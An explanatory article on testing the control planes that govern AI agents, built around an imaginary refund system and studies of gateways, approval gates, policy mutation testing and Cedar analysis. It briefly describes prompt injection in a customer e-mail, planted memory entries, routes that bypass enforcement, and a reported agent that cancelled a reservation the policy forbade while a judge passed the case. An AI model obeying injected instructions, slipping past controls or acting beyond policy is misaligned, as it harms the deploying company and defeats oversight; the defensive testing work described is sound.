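# Testing AI control planes under adversarial conditions

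## What an AI control plane does and what there is to test

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and software tools carry them out. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes an agent system as at least one generative model and "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools and some discretion in using them. Larger systems contain several sub-agents and more software to coordinate them. NIST limits its request to systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves, which leaves out ordinary chatbots. For example, an agent connected to a payment system can issue a mistaken refund, whereas a chatbot can only misstate the refund policy.

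An AI control plane consists of the systems outside an agent that set, enforce and withdraw the agent's authority. Each mechanism in it is called a control. Effects are the changes that the agent's actions cause in the outside world, such as a payment made or an e-mail sent.

The term "control plane" comes from computer networking. *Software-Defined Networking (SDN)* (Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues, 2015) defines it as the part that decides how network devices should forward packets and sends those decisions to the devices. The forwarding plane, or data plane, carries out the decisions by forwarding, dropping or changing the packets. *Brain API* (2026), one of several recent designs for agents, keeps this split, with the policy and decision engines in the control plane and the systems that perform the actions in the data plane.

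The term "control plane" is new for AI agents, and vendors use it loosely. The market research firm Forrester introduced its version in December 2025. Its *Announcing Our Evaluation Of The Agent Control Plane Market* describes a product that inventories, governs, orchestrates and assures agents from many vendors. Forrester's *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack* (2026) reports a February 2026 poll of 47 technology vendors in which 79% of those taking part called this a distinct product category, roughly what one would expect from companies hoping to sell such products. IBM's *What is an agent control plane?* adds deployment, request routing, version management and the agents' memory. Gartner, a rival research firm, prefers the label "AI agent management platforms", which Quickenden (2026) quotes with its definition in *Microsoft Leads Gartner Magic Quadrant for AI Agent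 Management*. Fiddler AI, itself a vendor, calls "control plane" a catch-all in *The Control Plane for AI Agents* and gives Microsoft, GitHub and Databricks as examples of companies using it.

The narrow sense is the useful one for testing because a test needs something that can fail. A dashboard that counts agents cannot stop them, though it may still be worth having.

The control plane also has to be separate from the agent's own work. Forrester argues that oversight outside the agent's execution loop remains available when the agent behaves unpredictably. This doesn't require separate machines, and *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) allows a small system to run governance and execution in a single process. The important separation is in who can change what. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' authorization rules, requires that the agent be able to request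 actions but not change the policy or issue approvals, and that the monitor be protected against tampering.

### One refund, step by step

An imaginary retailer lets agents handle refunds. An orchestrator agent receives each case and delegates, or passes part of its authority, to three others: a lookup agent that reads orders, a refund agent that requests payments and an e-mail agent that writes to customers. All four share a memory store. Their requests go to a gateway, which holds the only credential the payment provider accepts. The system also has a policy engine, an approval queue for refunds above $500 and a key that signs the agents' credentials, all behind the gateway.

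A customer asks for $640 back on a broken chair.

1. The orchestrator delegates the payment to the refund agent, which receives a signed credential. The credential names the agent, the source of its authority, what it may do and when that permission ends.
2. The refund agent asks the gateway to pay $640. The gateway is the enforcement point, the place where a requested action goes through, waits or meets a refusal. It checks the signature, the time limit and whether anyone has revoked the credential.
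3. The policy engine compares the request with the company's rules. Does the order exist? Is $640 more than the customer paid? Has the company refunded this chair already? Nothing is wrong here, but the amount is above $500, so the decision is to hold.
4. The request waits in the approval queue until an employee reads it and approves.
5. The gateway confirms that the approval matches this order and this amount and is still in date. It then adds the payment credential, which the refund agent never sees, and calls the payment provider.
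6. The money moves. This is the effect, and from here the company can at best reverse it.
7. The log stores the request, the credential, the rule that applied, the approver's name and the result.

Most of this is ordinary security engineering. NIST's design for "zero trust" networks, which don't trust a request just because of where it comes from, has the same basic structure. A policy engine makes and logs the decision, a policy administrator passes it on, and an enforcement point opens or closes the connection, including when someone revokes an earlier approval.

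Conventional policy engines judge each request alone, but a series of permitted actions by agents can add up to a forbidden one, as Tallam (2026) points out in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*. For example, the lookup agent may read a customer's address, and the e-mail agent may write to people outside the company. Together, these permissions allow the agents to send one customer's address to another. Tallam proposes that each decision take account of the session so far and have more possible outcomes than yes and no: pause, escalate to a person, narrow the permission, modify the request, defer it, or roll back what has already happened.

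### Complete mediation

None of the seven steps protects anything if the money can leave by a route that bypasses them. Complete mediation means that every route to an effect passes through an enforcement point. The check must also happen before the effect, because a monitor that reacts afterwards can only shorten the damage. In *AgentBouncer* (2026), which guards software-writing agents, mediating a system call (a program's request to the operating system) means intercepting and evaluating it before it runs, so that a denied operation never takes effect.

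*CONTINUITY* (2026) shows the simplest form of this failure with a test program that deliberately includes a direct path around the checks for comparison. When that path is open, the forbidden effect happens even though every check on the normal path still works correctly. At the refund company, all payments go through the gateway only if it has the only copy of the payment credential. If an old finance script contained a forgotten copy, payments could bypass the gateway, and every test of the gateway would still pass.

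The routes from an agent to the system are hard to count, and few companies have made a proper inventory of them. The first version of *Governed MCP* (2026), a system that checks agents' tool calls inside an operating system's kernel, reported 123 paths, all of them mediated. A later version withdrew that figure after a rebuilt test harness listed every reachable synchronous path and found 59, of which 43 were mediated. The later version still claims complete mediation for two kinds of interface, but it reports six ungated paths in the system-call interface.

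Where the monitor sits also limits what it can catch. *Kairos* (2026) notes that monitors in the layer that dispatches tool calls see only the actions an agent declares, and argues for a monitor at the boundary between the agent's isolated environment and the host machine. If the refund agent can run scripts, a monitor in the dispatch layer may record "run script" and miss the payment request inside the script.

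### The controls

Six kinds of control are common in agent systems. How well each would withstand an attack is only a hypothesis until someone has tried to defeat it.

| Control | What it does | At the refund company |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | Holds an action until a person or another authority decides on it | Refunds above $500 wait in the queue |
| Circuit breaker | Cuts off an agent or service automatically when a measured quantity crosses a threshold | Refunds stop when the hourly total passes a set sum |
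| Quarantine | Isolates an agent and what its output has reached, while the rest of the system keeps running | The lookup agent loses its connections, and the other agents stop reading the memory entries it wrote |
| Revocation | Withdraws a credential or grant before its time limit; in a revocation cascade, everything derived from it goes too | Revoking the orchestrator's credential also ends the authority it passed to the other three agents |
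| Expiry enforcement | Refuses a credential, approval or grant once its time limit has passed | An approval that lapsed on Monday cannot release a payment on Friday |
| Context-poisoning detector | Looks for false or hostile content that someone has planted in what an agent reads or remembers | The detector flags a memory entry that gives one customer "standing approval" for any refund |

To handle revocation and expiry, a control plane needs a rule for delegated authority. In Tallam's model, an agent's effective authority is the intersection of the permissions along its chain of delegation, and an expired permission grants nothing. Suppose the orchestrator may approve payments of up to $2,000 and the refund agent holds a credential for $5,000. The refund agent can still pay out at most $2,000, and nothing once the orchestrator's permission expires.

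Some controls use a model of their own. A network proxy looks up whether a connection is allowed, but an agent gateway may have to judge whether a tool call leaks data. Fiddler AI thinks the networking analogy fails here. AgentBouncer, for instance, sends requests outside its prepared profile to a language model, which assesses whether the operation is necessary and safe. AgentBouncer then caches the verdict for the rest of the agent's run. Testers have to treat such a control differently from a fixed rule, because the same request may get a different verdict on another run, and one wrong "allow" in the cache applies to every repeat of that request.

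### Why testing the model does not test the controls

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as an e-mail, a web page or a tool's output. The model may then follow them as if its user had given them.

Suppose a tester writes "refund $5,000 to this account" into a customer's e-mail, and the model ignores it. The company has learned how that model behaved with that prompt on that day, but nothing about the gateway, because no request reached it. The result may no longer hold if the company replaces the model next month. Even in a test of the whole system, if no payment goes through, the tester can tell only from the log whether the model ignored the instruction or a control refused the payment.

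Testers can avoid this problem by leaving the model out. *CONTINUITY*'s reference implementation calls no language model. It assumes that the planning component is hostile, and it creates the attack requests directly. A tester at the refund company can do the same by sending the gateway a $5,000 request with a valid refund-agent credential and no approval. The gateway should refuse to pay, whether or not a model could have been manipulated into making the request.

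Filtering the model's text is no substitute either. Sharma and Shah observe that the side effects may already have occurred by the time an output filter runs.

The model's behaviour still matters. A monitor cannot enforce a rule that nobody wrote, and a $40 refund to someone who deserves none may satisfy every rule the company has. If a compromised directory supplies the wrong address, *Agenra*'s monitor will follow its lookup rule correctly and still get the wrong result. Tallam treats inaccurate summaries as a question of model quality, outside the architecture's scope. That boundary is hard to keep at an approval queue, because an employee who relies on the agent's account of the case can approve a bad refund even when the gate works as designed. Both the model and the control plane therefore need testing, and a good score on one cannot replace a test of the other.

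### Four kinds of exercise

Policy validation tests whether the rules produce the decisions the company intended. The tester submits known-bad inputs, which the policy engine should refuse or flag, and known-good inputs, which it should allow. Without the known-good inputs, a policy engine that refused everything would pass every test. At the refund company, the obvious cases test the $500 threshold: a refund of exactly $500, one of $500.01, and a $640 refund split into two of $320.

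A chaos experiment tests what happens to the agents' authority when part of the control plane breaks. The tester predicts the response, then disables a component within set limits, for example by cutting the gateway off from the policy engine. If refunds continue without policy checks, the control has failed open. If they stop, it has failed closed, which prevents improper refunds but also blocks legitimate ones.

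In a key-compromise drill, the company assumes that a thief already has the signing key. The drill tests how long the company takes to make the stolen key useless and whether it can find every credential the thief signed. The company also has to get new credentials to its legitimate agents, or the recovery will itself cause an outage.

Red-teaming tests whether someone who is trying to cause a forbidden effect can do so by any route. A red team is a group of people or programs that attack a system with its owner's permission, and it need not respect the divisions between controls. It might plant a false memory entry so that the approver sees a misleading summary, or ignore the agents and look for the old finance script.

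Official guidance now recommends some of this work. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a voluntary list of ten practices from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, includes validating the monitors and verifying containment before an agent resumes activity after an incident. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say it may also apply to companies that deploy them.

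## Turning a control into a claim that a test can refute

An approval gate amounts to a prediction that if an agent requests a $640 refund that nobody has approved, the money will not move. Until someone sends such a request, this is a hypothesis that the company has reasons to believe but has not tested. A gate from a mature product is more likely to work than a hastily written script, but either could fail.

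Daily use tests most software to some extent. If the lookup agent stops finding orders, customers complain within the hour. But nobody complains when the approval gate stops holding large refunds, because customers just get their money sooner. Requests that the gate should refuse are rare, so a broken gate can look the same as a working one for months.

### GitLab's backups

GitLab, which hosts software projects, had this problem with its backups. On January 31, 2017, an engineer trying to repair a lagging copy of the company's database started deleting files from the live database by mistake, and removed about 300 GB before stopping. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes what happened when the staff looked for a backup.

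A daily job was supposed to upload a backup of GitLab's database to Amazon's storage service, but the storage was empty. The job failed because it used version 9.2 of the backup program on a version 9.6 database. The receiving mail server rejected the job's error e-mails because they lacked the right authentication. GitLab had not switched on its cloud provider's disk snapshots for the database servers because it assumed that its other backup procedures were enough.

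The company recovered from a snapshot an engineer had taken by hand about six hours earlier for an unrelated load test. It still lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 user accounts.

The backup job rested on an untested prediction that GitLab could restore its data when needed, and the normal running of the site never required a restore. Attempting one would have revealed that the backup storage was empty. The e-mail alert was a second untested control, and it failed too. The snapshot procedure, which GitLab ran every day to fill its test system, did work. According to the postmortem, nobody had tested the backups regularly because nobody was responsible for doing so.

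Agent systems fail in the same way. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) report a case from their own software, which runs agents in repeated attempts at a task. All 69 task definitions declared a time limit. The software validated the limit, displayed it before each run and recorded it afterwards, but checked elapsed time against it only between attempts. So one attempt at a task with a 120-second limit ran for over 300 seconds, until an unrelated default setting stopped it.

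Enforcing the limits then exposed another fault. Of the 69 definitions, 65 allowed 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, but a real agent's median turn took 48 seconds. Nobody had noticed because the demonstration program used in testing needed only 0.4 seconds. For every declared limit, Bhardwaj and colleagues now ask which of their tests would fail if someone deleted the code that enforces it. If none would fail, the limit may not be constraining anything.

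### Two objections

A test finds only the failures it looks for, and *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) explains why no amount of testing removes this problem. No observation can show that a system is secure, because a later attack may still succeed. But a successful attack shows that the system is insecure, so testing a control can refute the claim that it is sufficient.

The objection holds when a team tests a control repeatedly with the same inputs. Bhardwaj and colleagues deliberately damaged pieces of work to see whether their automatic checks would accept them. After they repaired the checks, the checks accepted none of 209 damaged samples. They then froze the checks and tried a new family of defects, and the checks wrongly accepted 23.3%. The earlier defects had also guided the repairs, so catching them all was little evidence that the checks would catch others. An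 attacker who studies the control is even harder to anticipate. But these are reasons to vary the tests, and even the crudest test would have shown that GitLab's backups were failing.

Even a very good design or a mathematical proof does not make testing redundant. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems whose code came with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers. Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, quotes the study's finding that the bugs lay where verified parts met other components: in the specification, the layer connecting the system to its surroundings, and the auxiliary tools. More than eight months of searching found no bugs in the proved protocols.

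A more recent case has the same pattern. The blog kirancodes.me describes using an AI agent to test a compression program proved correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The agent ran more than 105 million fuzzing tests, which feed a program masses of malformed input, and found no memory flaws in the proved code. It found a memory flaw in the software that runs Lean programs, and a way to disable the compression program through a file parser that nobody had verified.

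A proof can also be about something the company never deployed. Bhardwaj and colleagues had a correct theorem about a hash chain, a linked record that exposes tampering, but through four releases their software did not write a hash chain. So a proof, including one about an authorization policy, reduces what needs testing, but some questions can be answered only by testing the running system, such as whether the deployed code is the code that was proved and whether a request can bypass it.

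### Writing the claim

A testable claim has the form "given input X, effect Y does not occur within time T". For the approval gate, it might read "given a request for a $640 refund with a valid refund-agent credential and no approval, no payment leaves the company's account within 48 hours". The wording in the policy document is probably closer to "high-value refunds require approval", which is fine as a rule but doesn't specify what would count as breaking it.

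X should be precise enough for a colleague to send the same request. Y has to be an effect. "The gateway returns a refusal" does not qualify, because the gateway might refuse a request after passing a copy of it to the payment provider.

People leave out T, the time limit. Herley points out that a prediction that something will happen can never be proved wrong if it has no deadline. Similarly, a control can never pass a test of the claim "no payment will ever leave", because the test would never end. The time limit should be long enough to cover the slowest route to the effect. For example, if a retry queue resubmits failed requests at midnight, a tester who checks the account after five minutes will miss the payment.

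### Building the inputs

The known-bad input should differ from a legitimate request in only one respect. If the $640 request lacks an approval and also carries an expired credential, the gateway may refuse it because of the credential, and the test doesn't show whether the approval gate works. *Vibe-Trading* (2026), a software environment for trading agents, follows this rule by testing each boundary with a valid request that must proceed and a targeted change that the system must block. All 250 boundary cases passed, which is to be expected of a regression suite that developers run on their own system.

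The valid request is the known-good input. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a test can be without one. The researchers gave AI reviewers the same operations with different evidence of permission, half of it valid. One reviewer allowed none of the 80 forbidden requests, which looks perfect, but it also allowed only 10 of the 80 permitted ones. In 58 of the 80 forbidden cases, the system blocked the operation by default because the reviewer's output was unreadable. When the same model had to answer in a fixed format, it still allowed no forbidden requests and completed 71 permitted ones.

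The cause can also be the information the control receives. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested safeguards that checked evidence before an agent changed a database. In the cases Im traced, the summary of the evidence had omitted the order status and the customer's authentication, so the safeguards rejected valid requests. The safeguards also did not significantly reduce forbidden changes.

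Permitting a request should allow only the intended action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends checking that this action succeeds while neighbouring destructive actions still fail. At the refund company, the $640 approval for the broken chair should release that payment, but not a payment of $6,400 or a refund on a different order.

The known-bad input is also worth running with the control switched off, in an isolated copy of the system. If the effect still doesn't occur, either something else was blocking it or the input could never have caused it. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026), which tests agents that develop trading strategies, reports that the system blocked unauthorized calls with enforcement on, but that the calls ran with enforcement off and left files behind that confirmed it. Such a run is also a practical way to answer the question about deleting the enforcement.

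### Making them harmless and traceable

Antivirus software has had a standard known-bad input since the early 1990s. The EICAR test file is a harmless program of 68 printable characters that most antivirus products treat as a virus by convention. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* compares testing with real viruses to setting fire to an office dustbin to see whether the smoke detector works. The file only prints a message identifying itself, and scanners usually report it under an obvious name, so nobody should mistake the test for an attack. Its designers kept it simple enough for a helpdesk worker to read out over the telephone.

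EICAR also supplies the file inside a zip archive, and inside a zip within a zip, to test how deep a scanner checks. Testers of agents can add layers in the same way, for example by sending the unapproved refund directly to the gateway, then through the refund agent, then through the orchestrator.

Users of the EICAR test file tend to forget its limits. AMTSO, an association of antivirus testers and vendors, stresses in *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016) that detecting the file shows only that a scanner is installed and active. A scanner recognises the file by its exact characters, so it could detect the file and still miss every real virus. Scanners have also mistaken real malware for the test file. The worm Bat/Bwg.a began with the EICAR characters, and many products reported it as the harmless file. In 2003 EICAR tightened the definition so that only a little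 blank space may follow the 68 characters.

Both problems can also occur in a test of the refund gateway. If the gateway has a rule that blocks anything marked "TEST", a refusal shows only that this rule works. If it exempts marked requests, an attacker can copy the mark. The tester should put a unique tag in a field that no rule reads, such as an internal reference number, and search for that tag afterwards. To make the request harmless, the tester can direct the refund to a bank account the company owns. The amount has to stay at $640, because a harmless $1 request would never reach the gate.

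### Staging, production and the failure condition

A staging environment is a test copy of the production system. Failures there do little harm, but the copy may differ from production in a way that affects the result. Zhang, Morin and colleagues (2018) note in *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* that test environments are usually smaller than production and run artificial workloads, either of which can hide defects. Testing in production avoids this problem but risks corrupting data, worsening service for customers and losing money.

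GitLab's backup job shows how a small difference between the test machine and the production machine could hide a failure. The job chose its version of the backup program by looking for a database directory on the machine it ran on. It ran on an application server, which had no such directory, so it fell back to the old version. On a database server it would have found the directory and picked the right version, so a test there would have passed.

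Testers can sensibly start in staging, then move to production with harmless inputs. The unapproved refund test is well suited to production because, if the gate fails, the money only moves between the company's own accounts. A test of whether an agent can delete the customer database is unsuitable for production, so the tester has to use a faithful copy or a disposable record.

The tester should write down what counts as failure before running anything, because afterwards they may be tempted to explain an unwelcome payment as a quirk of the set-up. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) fixes its source code, policy and tasks in advance and records a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each file so that any later change would be visible. The failure condition should also come from the claim, not from the code. Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote a test for a reserve that had to be less than half of a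 time limit. For a limit of 60 seconds, the test required exactly 30 because the software returned that value. The test therefore passed despite the bug, and would have failed if the bug had been fixed.

A run in which no request reaches the control is inconclusive, even if the outcome looks good, so testers need a third category besides pass and fail. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) gives pass and fail conditions for each of its tests. In one, the tester prompts an agent to delete a file, and the test passes if the agent cannot use a tool that is not on the approved list. But the file also survives if the model declines to try. *Reliable Before Profitable* avoids this ambiguity by counting how often the agent had the opportunity, how often it acted on it, and how often a violation followed.

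### Measuring at the effect

The tester should check the account to find out whether money moved. Transcripts, status messages and the control's own log are easier to collect, but each can be wrong about whether it did.

Im measured how wrong a transcript can be by running agents through 2,160 airline and retail customer-service cases and recording every change to the database. In one case, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the policy did not allow anyone to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway and ended the conversation politely. A language model judging the transcript passed the case.

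Human annotators confirmed 11 such forbidden changes in a sample of 120 cases. The judge approved 10 or 11 of them, depending on what other material it was given, and a stronger model approved 6. When given the policy document, the stronger model caught all 11 but also rejected most of the cases the agent had handled correctly. A simple rule caught all 11 without using a model, by comparing whether the task called for a database change with whether one had occurred.

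When the judge assessed a case twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but its verdict matched the benchmark's comparison of the final database state only 56.2% of the time.

Applying Im's rule requires knowing whether a change was legitimate, which a tester knows from having made the input but a live service often cannot tell. The rule is too coarse for some purposes because it accepts any change when the task calls for a change, so a refund of the wrong amount would pass. Liu (2026) recorded more detail in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, which ran 18 attacks and 25 legitimate workflows against controls on agents' tool calls. The test system logged the destination and full content of every write and delivery, so it could distinguish a wrong destination from an empty message and a first payment from a repeated one. It did not use the task's reported status to decide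 whether an attack had succeeded.

Liu also scores the audit record separately from prevention. A gateway may stop a payment and leave no usable record of why, or leave an excellent record of a payment it should have stopped. A company that wants both prevention and a usable record should write a separate claim for each.

Even checking the account directly can mislead a tester who expects to find no payment, because a mistyped account number or a broken query also returns "No payment found." Bhardwaj and colleagues call a check vacuous if it passes whenever the thing it checks is absent, and they found 47 vacuous checks in their own released software. The known-good refund guards against this. If the query that found no unapproved payment also returns the approved $640, it can evidently detect payments.

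### KedgeFlow's twelve boundary tests

*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) applies most of this procedure to a control plane for agents that manage company infrastructure. The tested action is draining a node, which means taking one server in a group out of service. This is routine maintenance on a test server but a serious mistake on a production database.

The control plane first authorises the requested action by checking it against the policy. It then issues a grant, a signed permission for that exact action on that exact server. Each grant refers to a single-use allowance. When the agent presents the grant, the gateway checks it and claims the allowance, marking it as used in a shared record. The gateway then obtains a credential for the server, checks again that the policy and ownership are current, and dispatches the request. The effect occurs only when the target commits the change.

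The twelve tests count these events separately. The table groups together tests with the same counts.

| Test | Authorisations | Grants | Claims | Dispatches | Committed effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four without valid permission: hostile text in a runbook, a forged approval in a tool's output, a call with no grant, a call with an invalid grant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four that misuse a real grant: a changed server, changed parameters, an altered grant, a grant meant for another gateway | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
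| 32 simultaneous calls on one allowance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A lost response, then a second call | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A harmful action under a permissive policy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three attempts to reach the target directly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows whether the harm occurred, and the others show which control prevented it. In the test where an agent gets permission to drain one server and then names another, the counts show an authorisation and a grant but no claim, so the gateway detected the mismatch before using up the allowance. If the counts had instead shown a claim and a dispatch but no committed effect, that would have meant the gateway let the altered request through and only the target's own check stopped it. Someone who measured only the effect would have wrongly credited the gateway with stopping the request.

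The separate counts also show a problem that would not be visible from the effect alone. A claim uses up the allowance even if the action later fails, so a gateway that claimed the allowance before checking the request would let an attacker waste legitimate permissions with malformed requests.

In the race, 32 simultaneous calls tried to use one allowance. The result was one claim, one dispatch, one committed effect and 31 refusals. This result matters because two gateways that check a permission separately can both find it unused. He and Yu also tested the shared record by itself, with 6,560 simultaneous attempts to claim 82 allowances. Each allowance went to exactly one claimant. Those attempts involved no target, so they are evidence about claims but not about effects.

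In the lost-response test, the target drained the server and then returned an error. The gateway could not determine whether the change had happened, so it recorded the outcome as unknown. When a second call arrived with a new request number, the gateway refused it because the allowance was already used up. If the gateway had treated the error as proof that nothing had happened, the agent could have repeated the action. Repeating a drain may be harmless, but repeating a refund means paying twice. The drawback is that when the change did not happen, the legitimate action stays blocked until someone obtains evidence from the target, and He and Yu accept that this could take indefinitely long.

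In the permissive-policy test, He and Yu deliberately loosened the policy, and an undesirable drain received a valid authorisation, grant and claim, and took effect. Every mechanism after the policy worked as designed. The test's row in the table is identical to that of the race, where a committed effect was the correct result, so the counts cannot be used to tell a good action from a bad one. This run could have been judged a failure only against a claim about which servers must stay in service.

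All the counts come from a small, artificial set-up. The shared record had three copies, as it might in a real company, but all three were on one workstation. The target was a mock server, and scripts issued the hostile requests, so the tests don't estimate how often a real model would make them. Scripts also stood in for caller authentication and the service that approves actions. He and Yu did not crash any component during a run. They also did not restore the shared record from a backup, which could make spent allowances usable again. All three attempts to bypass the gateway failed, but they covered only three routes, and the test code had access to the credential that the target accepts.

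The design also does not yet cover a harmful case. Suppose a service has three healthy servers and needs two, and two agents each get permission to drain a different server. Each request matches its grant and uses its own allowance, so the gateway allows both, and the service is left with one server.

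## Checking the policy rules before and after they go live

KedgeFlow's permissive-policy test showed that a gateway enforces a mistaken rule as reliably as a correct one, so the rules need their own tests.

### The refund rule as code

Policy as code means writing authorization rules in a language that software can evaluate, and keeping them in files that people can review, version and test. The practice isn't specific to agents. Foalem, Khomh and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Policy-as-Code Adoption in Open-Source Software Projects*, examined the use of nine such tools across 399 code repositories. Agent systems use languages such as Rego, which runs on the Open Policy Agent engine, and Cedar, which comes from Amazon Web Services.

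At the refund company, the rule that refunds above $500 need approval might look like this in Cedar, with amounts in cents:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"PayRefund", resource)
when { context.amount <= 50000 || context.approved };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"PayRefund", resource)
when { context.amount > context.paid };
```

The two vertical bars mean "or". Cedar denies any request that no permit rule covers, and a single matching forbid rule overrides every permit. So a refund goes through if it is at most $500 or has an approval, but never if it exceeds what the customer paid. When only the approval is missing, the gateway sends the request to the queue.

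The rule is easy to read but has a serious hole, because it limits the size of each refund and not the total. An agent can pay out $640 as two refunds of $320 without any employee seeing either. It can also send three refunds of $500 for the same $640 chair, $1,500 in all, because the forbid rule compares each refund separately with the price.

The fix is to add the amount already refunded on the order to both conditions. Cedar is stateless by design, as Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) note in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, so it cannot keep that total. The gateway has to look it up and pass it in. Even then, someone could spread the refunds over many orders.

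### Examples and coverage

An example-based test is a request together with the decision it should get. Four tests for the refund rules, all on a $640 order, might be:

- A: $40 without approval, which the rules should allow
- B: $640 without approval, which they should deny
- C: $640 with approval, which they should allow
- D: $700 with approval, which they should deny

Such tests take little effort, and they catch the mistakes that someone thought to look for. They also need to include inputs that the rules should allow. A worked example from Microsoft lacks these, because it tests a rule against e-mailing people outside the company only by checking that an outside address is denied.

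Testing one request at a time cannot expose the splitting problem, because a $320 refund without approval should pass. The tester has to send both halves and check the total.

Coverage measures how much of the policy the examples exercise. *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (2023) lists versions that count policies, rules or conditions. Low coverage is a useful warning that some rule is untested, but high coverage is weaker evidence that the tests are adequate. Tests A to D achieve full condition coverage, making every condition in the refund rules true at least once and false at least once, but none of them shows whether a refund of exactly $500 needs approval. This detail is easy to get wrong. An example rule in AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* permits refunds "< 500", so it would refuse one of exactly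 $500.

### Changing the rule to test the tests

Mutation testing measures whether the tests would catch a mistake in the rule. The tester makes a small change to a copy of the rule, called a mutant, and runs the tests on it. The mutant is "killed" if any test fails and survives if they all pass. The 2023 survey credits Martin and colleagues with first applying the method to access-control policies.

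Here are eight mutants of the refund rules:

| Change | Tests that fail |
|---|---|
| Raise the limit from $500 to $5,000 | B |
| Replace "or" with "and" | A, C |
| Delete "or approved" | C |
| Replace "approved" with "not approved" | B, C |
| Delete the forbid rule | D |
| Forbid refunds equal to the price, as well as larger ones | C |
| Replace "at most $500" with "less than $500" | None |
| Raise the limit from $500 to $600 | None |

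The mutation score is the number of mutants killed divided by the total, here 6/8, or 75%. Adding tests at $500 and $500.01 kills the last two mutants and raises the score to 100%.

Some mutants cannot be killed because they behave the same as the original rule. For example, replacing "at most 50,000 cents" with "less than 50,001 cents" has no effect, because the amounts are whole numbers. Testers should leave these equivalent mutants out of the total, though recognising them takes judgement.

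Even a score of 100% would not reveal the splitting problem, because every mutant is a small change to the rule the company wrote, and that rule contains no running total to change.

The method also works on the software around the rules. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) applied it to Oathpost, a control system Shaw built for agents. Oathpost evaluates each request with two separately written engines and makes no decision if they disagree about which rules failed. Shaw made 350 mutants of the engines and their shared helper code, and 343 loaded. For 66% of those, the engines disagreed on at least one test case, so Oathpost would have stopped deciding such requests. Another 25% survived every case, although some were probably equivalent mutants. Five mutants in the shared code changed both engines' answers in the same way, and only a human-written expected result exposed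 them.

Two other projects have adapted mutation testing to permissions. *Text2NGAC* (2026), which describes a system that extracts access policies from text, defines eight kinds of change, such as removing a permission or turning one into a prohibition. It reports that these changes exposed a gap that the developers had unknowingly shipped in the system's own verifier. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) defines fourteen kinds, including changes to delegation, the tools an agent may use and its restrictions.

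### Checking every possible request

Automated reasoning can check a property over all requests instead of a sample. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes how this works for Cedar. A compiler translates the rules into a logical formula, and a program called a solver searches for a request that would break the property. For the refund rules, it could search for a refund above $500 that they permit without approval, and it can return such a request as a counterexample. If none exists, the property holds for every request that the policy's schema, its list of possible facts and actions, can describe.

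The same tools can compare two versions of a policy. In AWS's example, a photo-sharing service lets people see their own photos and any public image. A developer splits this rule into three simpler ones, including one that forbids access to private photos. Although the new version looks equivalent, the analysis shows that it is less permissive, because owners can no longer open their own private photos. A few example tests could easily have missed that case.

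Some checks don't require anyone to specify a property to verify. AWS's agent gateway service checks for rules that can never permit anything, such as one requiring a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum", and for rules that always permit an action. It also checks for conflicts between rules, and does not attach a policy set if it finds such errors.

But the faulty refund rule would also pass the solver's check, because it does block any single refund above $500 without approval. The $640 can still be paid out as two refunds of $320. A solver can check the running total only if someone thinks to specify it.

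Checking matters more now that language models write rules. AWS announced in March 2026 that customers can describe a rule in ordinary language and have the service convert it to Cedar (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*). In *AutoCedar*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) measured how much checking helps with such conversions. In their system, a reviewer approves small statements of what the requirements mean. Software combines these into requests that the policy must allow and limits on what it may allow. A model then drafts the policy, and a verifier returns any failures to the model. On 200 cases with an independent reference policy, the system's policy was equivalent to the reference in 89%, compared with 66% when the same model wrote the policy directly.

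The remaining errors can start in the schema, before the verifier has anything to check. Vatsa and colleagues give the example of a musician who lets "band members" download her album. If the schema records that a user is in a band but not which band, members of any band can download it. No later check can find the mistake, because every check uses the same schema. *ActGov* (2026) also keeps a person in the process. A model drafts rules from tool descriptions, records of ordinary tasks and past attacks, and an administrator reviews the rules after formal checks.

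### Replaying old traffic and running in shadow

Replay means sending recorded requests through a new version of the policy and examining every decision that changes. It catches rules that would disrupt ordinary work, including work the policy's author forgot about. It misses anything absent from the recording, which usually includes attacks. The recording must also contain the facts as they stood at the time, such as the amount already refunded on each order.

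Mondl and colleagues used replay to evaluate Cedar rules for agents that handle medical records. A model had written most of these rules from an 88-rule policy in ordinary English. Earlier researchers had hand-coded safeguards for 23 of the 88. In recorded runs with those safeguards on, the agents tried to change a record in 86 of 300 ordinary tasks, and the Cedar rules blocked 85 of the 86. In the corresponding runs with hostile prompts, the Cedar rules blocked 32 of 32.

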